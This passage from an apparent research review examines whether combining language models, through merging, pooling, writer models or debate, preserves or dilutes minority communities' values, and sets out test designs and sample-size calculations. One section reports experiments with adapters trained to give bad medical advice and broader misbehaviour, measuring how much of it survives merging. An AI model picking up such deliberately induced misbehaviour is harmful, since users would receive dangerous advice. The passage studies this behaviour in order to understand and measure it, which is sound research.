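| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, partner with the same misbehaviour | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |

Almost none of the misbehaviour remained after an equal-weight merge with a harmless partner, whereas linear pooling would have kept half of it. Logarithmic pooling predicts such a steep loss when one component gives an answer almost no probability. The comparison with a like-minded partner shows that merging itself doesn't destroy the behaviour. This suggests that merging models trained on different communities' values would keep what the models share and lose most of what is found in only one. However, values may behave differently from bad medical advice, which everyone agrees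 is bad.

The behaviour the adapters learned directly lasted longer than its wider effects. For the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, 37% of the bad medical advice remained at a partner weight of 0.4, compared with 10% of the broad misbehaviour. Across four adapters and seven weights, the difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases and never reversed. A minority component trained on posts about illness might likewise keep its answers about illness but lose the same outlook on schooling or inheritance. The team should therefore include conflict questions far from the training material.

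A component's weight in the formula also doesn't reliably predict its influence. When Zhou and Rodolà left the adapters at their natural sizes, one harmless partner with a weight of 0.1 removed the misbehaviour completely. A community whose adapter makes small changes may therefore need a larger weight than its population share suggests. The merging method matters too. With a partner weight of 0.1 on Qwen2.5-14B, plain averaging kept 85% of the broad misbehaviour, while TIES kept 48%. TIES drops small changes and elects one sign for each parameter, much as Kim and Lee do.

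### Removing and duplicating components

Removing the minority component shows where a view came from. If the family-first answer appears as often as before, the base model or the writer of the joint answer supplied it, as happened with the objection in the injured-animal example. *Modular Pluralism* runs the reverse test by adding a missing community.

Duplicating the majority component shows whether each copy gets its own weight or the copies share one. If each copy gets a weight of 0.7 and the minority gets 0.3, rescaling the weights to sum to one lowers the minority's weight from 0.3 to 0.18. The family-first share then falls from 24.7% to 14.9% in the linear pool and from 8.4% to 3.7% in the logarithmic pool. If the two copies instead split the original weight of 0.7, none of the four outcomes changes, so the test can't distinguish them.

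*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related principle from social choice theory, independence of clones, under which adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change which of the other candidates wins. But that principle concerns duplicated answers, and copying a component duplicates a voter. An election should respond to new voters, so the duplication test is fair only if the copy represents nobody new. In a summary or a debate, where nobody sets the weights openly, the test is probably the quickest way to see whether a value's survival depends on how many components hold it.

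### Changing only the cue

For the cue test, the team writes each conflict question twice, changing only the phrase that names the family's community or the outlook the answer should follow. The size of the resulting shift in answers is again a poor guide on its own. One system might move from 1% to 23% family-first answers and another from 18% to 40%, a shift of 22 points in both. The first has a population total of 7.6%, so it has diluted the view. The second has the right total, 24.6%, but gives too many family-first answers to the majority. The team should also include the rewordings and consensus questions that the gain measure needs.

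Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues tried something similar when they added the country's name to the prompts for their adapters. The average distance from the survey answers fell from 0.487 to 0.401, while the correlation with the planted trust scores fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.67. The name brought out what the base model already associated with the country. A test of planted communities could avoid this by using invented names, which the base model can't have learned anything about.

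### Replacing the writer

In systems that combine models through text, one model usually writes the joint answer, and its own opinions may influence that answer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had language models rewrite texts that people had written for or against various policies and topics. When a rewrite reversed a text's position, the new position was disproportionately the one the model favoured. A minority view could therefore fare better or worse depending on which model writes the joint answer, even if the models being combined stay the same.

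To test this, the team keeps the components' comments fixed and changes only the writer. If the family-first share changes, the writer is at least part of the cause. If the share stays low with every writer, the view was probably missing or weak in the comments, although writers with similar training may share a bias. *Modular Pluralism* used six main models but didn't track individual views, so it can't show whether changing the writer restored any of them.

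Experiments can also vary the task given to the model that writes the combined answer. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), an answer synthesised from several models' answers lost to a single model's answer 82% of the time, which the study attributes to blending all the candidates into one compromise. Choosing one answer avoids the blend but drops the other views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) found that summaries of conflicting reviews got sharply worse when smaller or differently trained models wrote them. When a separate step settled what the summary should say before the model wrote it, results were stable across models. But that step used a compromise rule, so stable results could still blend the views.

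*Habermolt* (2026), which compares ways of turning agents' opinions into one group statement, isolated the counting step by applying two counting methods to the same rankings by the same agents. For debates, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) used questions from GlobalOpinionQA and groups of two or three models, and recorded each model's position before the discussion and after its last turn. With such records, a team can tell whether a view disappeared during the debate or in the final write-up.

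### How many answers, questions and training runs

Small samples can make a preserved view look diluted, or the reverse. Suppose the minority answer has a share p₁ under one condition and p₂ under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

sampled answers in each condition. This assumes that the answers are independent.

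| Share in one condition | Share in the other | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 8.4% | 78 |
| 24.7% | 20% | 1,230 |
| 8.9% | 2.1% | 170 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |

In the doctor's case, linear pooling gives 24.7% and logarithmic pooling gives 8.4%, a difference that a small team can detect easily. For one community among ten, merging should cause a drop from 8.9% to 2.1%. Detecting a loss of a few points, which is the most the smallest communities can lose, takes far more answers.

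These figures treat the doctor's question as the whole subject of the study. A finding about values in general also needs many questions, because a combination rule may erase the minority view on one question and leave it alone on the next. If τ is the standard deviation of the loss across questions, d is the average loss, V is the expression in square brackets above and the team samples m answers per question and condition, the number of questions it needs is roughly

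Q = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (τ² + V/m) / d²

If an average fall from 24.7% to 8.4% varies by 20 points from question to question, detecting it takes 90 questions with one answer each, 20 with ten answers each, and still 12 with unlimited answers. An experiment with 60 conflict questions and 20 answers to each would detect an average fall of about 8 points.

Zhou and Rodolà collected about 1,400 usable answers for each setting in their main tests, but from only eight questions. Their intervals seem to treat the answers as independent. The gap between the predicted 50% and the measured 1% is large enough to hold even with wider intervals, but the smaller differences are less certain. On Qwen2.5-14B, what seems to be the same mixture kept 51% of the broad misbehaviour in one comparison and 36% in another.

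Asking more questions does not reduce the noise that comes from training. Two adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that set the starting values and the order of examples) will answer somewhat differently. If the family-first share has a standard deviation of 4 points across such runs, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and a gap of up to 11 points could easily be chance. With five runs per condition, the standard error of the gap between the two averages falls to 2.5 points. An efficient way to repeat the training is to retrain the whole set of components each time and apply every combination rule to each set, so that all the rules are compared on the same components.

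Few studies repeat training to measure how much results vary between runs. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which compares merging with joint training and with averaging predictions, trained its reference model with four seeds. Each of its specialist models differs from that reference in one ingredient, a design that would suit experiments that plant a value in a model. The Gemma results in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* come from a single seed. Wu and colleagues ran their full system three times, and its average distance varied by at most 0.002, but they repeated only the writing of opinions and did no training. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues left training variation out of their intervals. Three pairs of their countries, such as Mexico and Russia, had identical training labels, so comparing the two adapters in each pair would give a rough estimate of that variation.

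Testing seven combination rules under ten conditions each would mean about 70 comparisons. At 5% significance, three or four would look like real effects by chance even if none existed. The team should therefore name its main comparisons before it starts.

### What published studies have tested

No study described here met all the conditions, but four of them covered different parts of the design.

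| | Zhou and Rodolà | Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues | *Modular Pluralism* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known values | Known behaviours | Planted preferences | No | Survey answers for most groups |
| Each component tested alone | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Rules compared | Several kinds of merging | None | One per target, plus a router | Three weightings |
| Untreated model | Yes | Yes, with different settings | Yes | Yes |
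| Prompt with the same information | No | Country name only | General request for diversity | General request for several viewpoints |
| Placebo component | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repeated training | No | No | Not reported | No training |
| Interventions | Weight in steps | Context cue | Added component, different writers | Different weights, different writer of opinions |

Zhou and Rodolà's study comes closest to testing preserving against averaging, but its components learned harmful habits, and it combines them only by merging. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues have the right kind of component but did not combine any. Their adapters are public, so with little new training another team could merge or pool the American and Mexican ones, which learned opposite answers.

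None of the four studies included a prompted control given the same information or trained the components more than once. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by target and by the people whose answers served as the reference. None of the 29 measured Overton pluralism against a subgroup's views, which is the test that would show whether one answer given to everyone still includes a small community's position.
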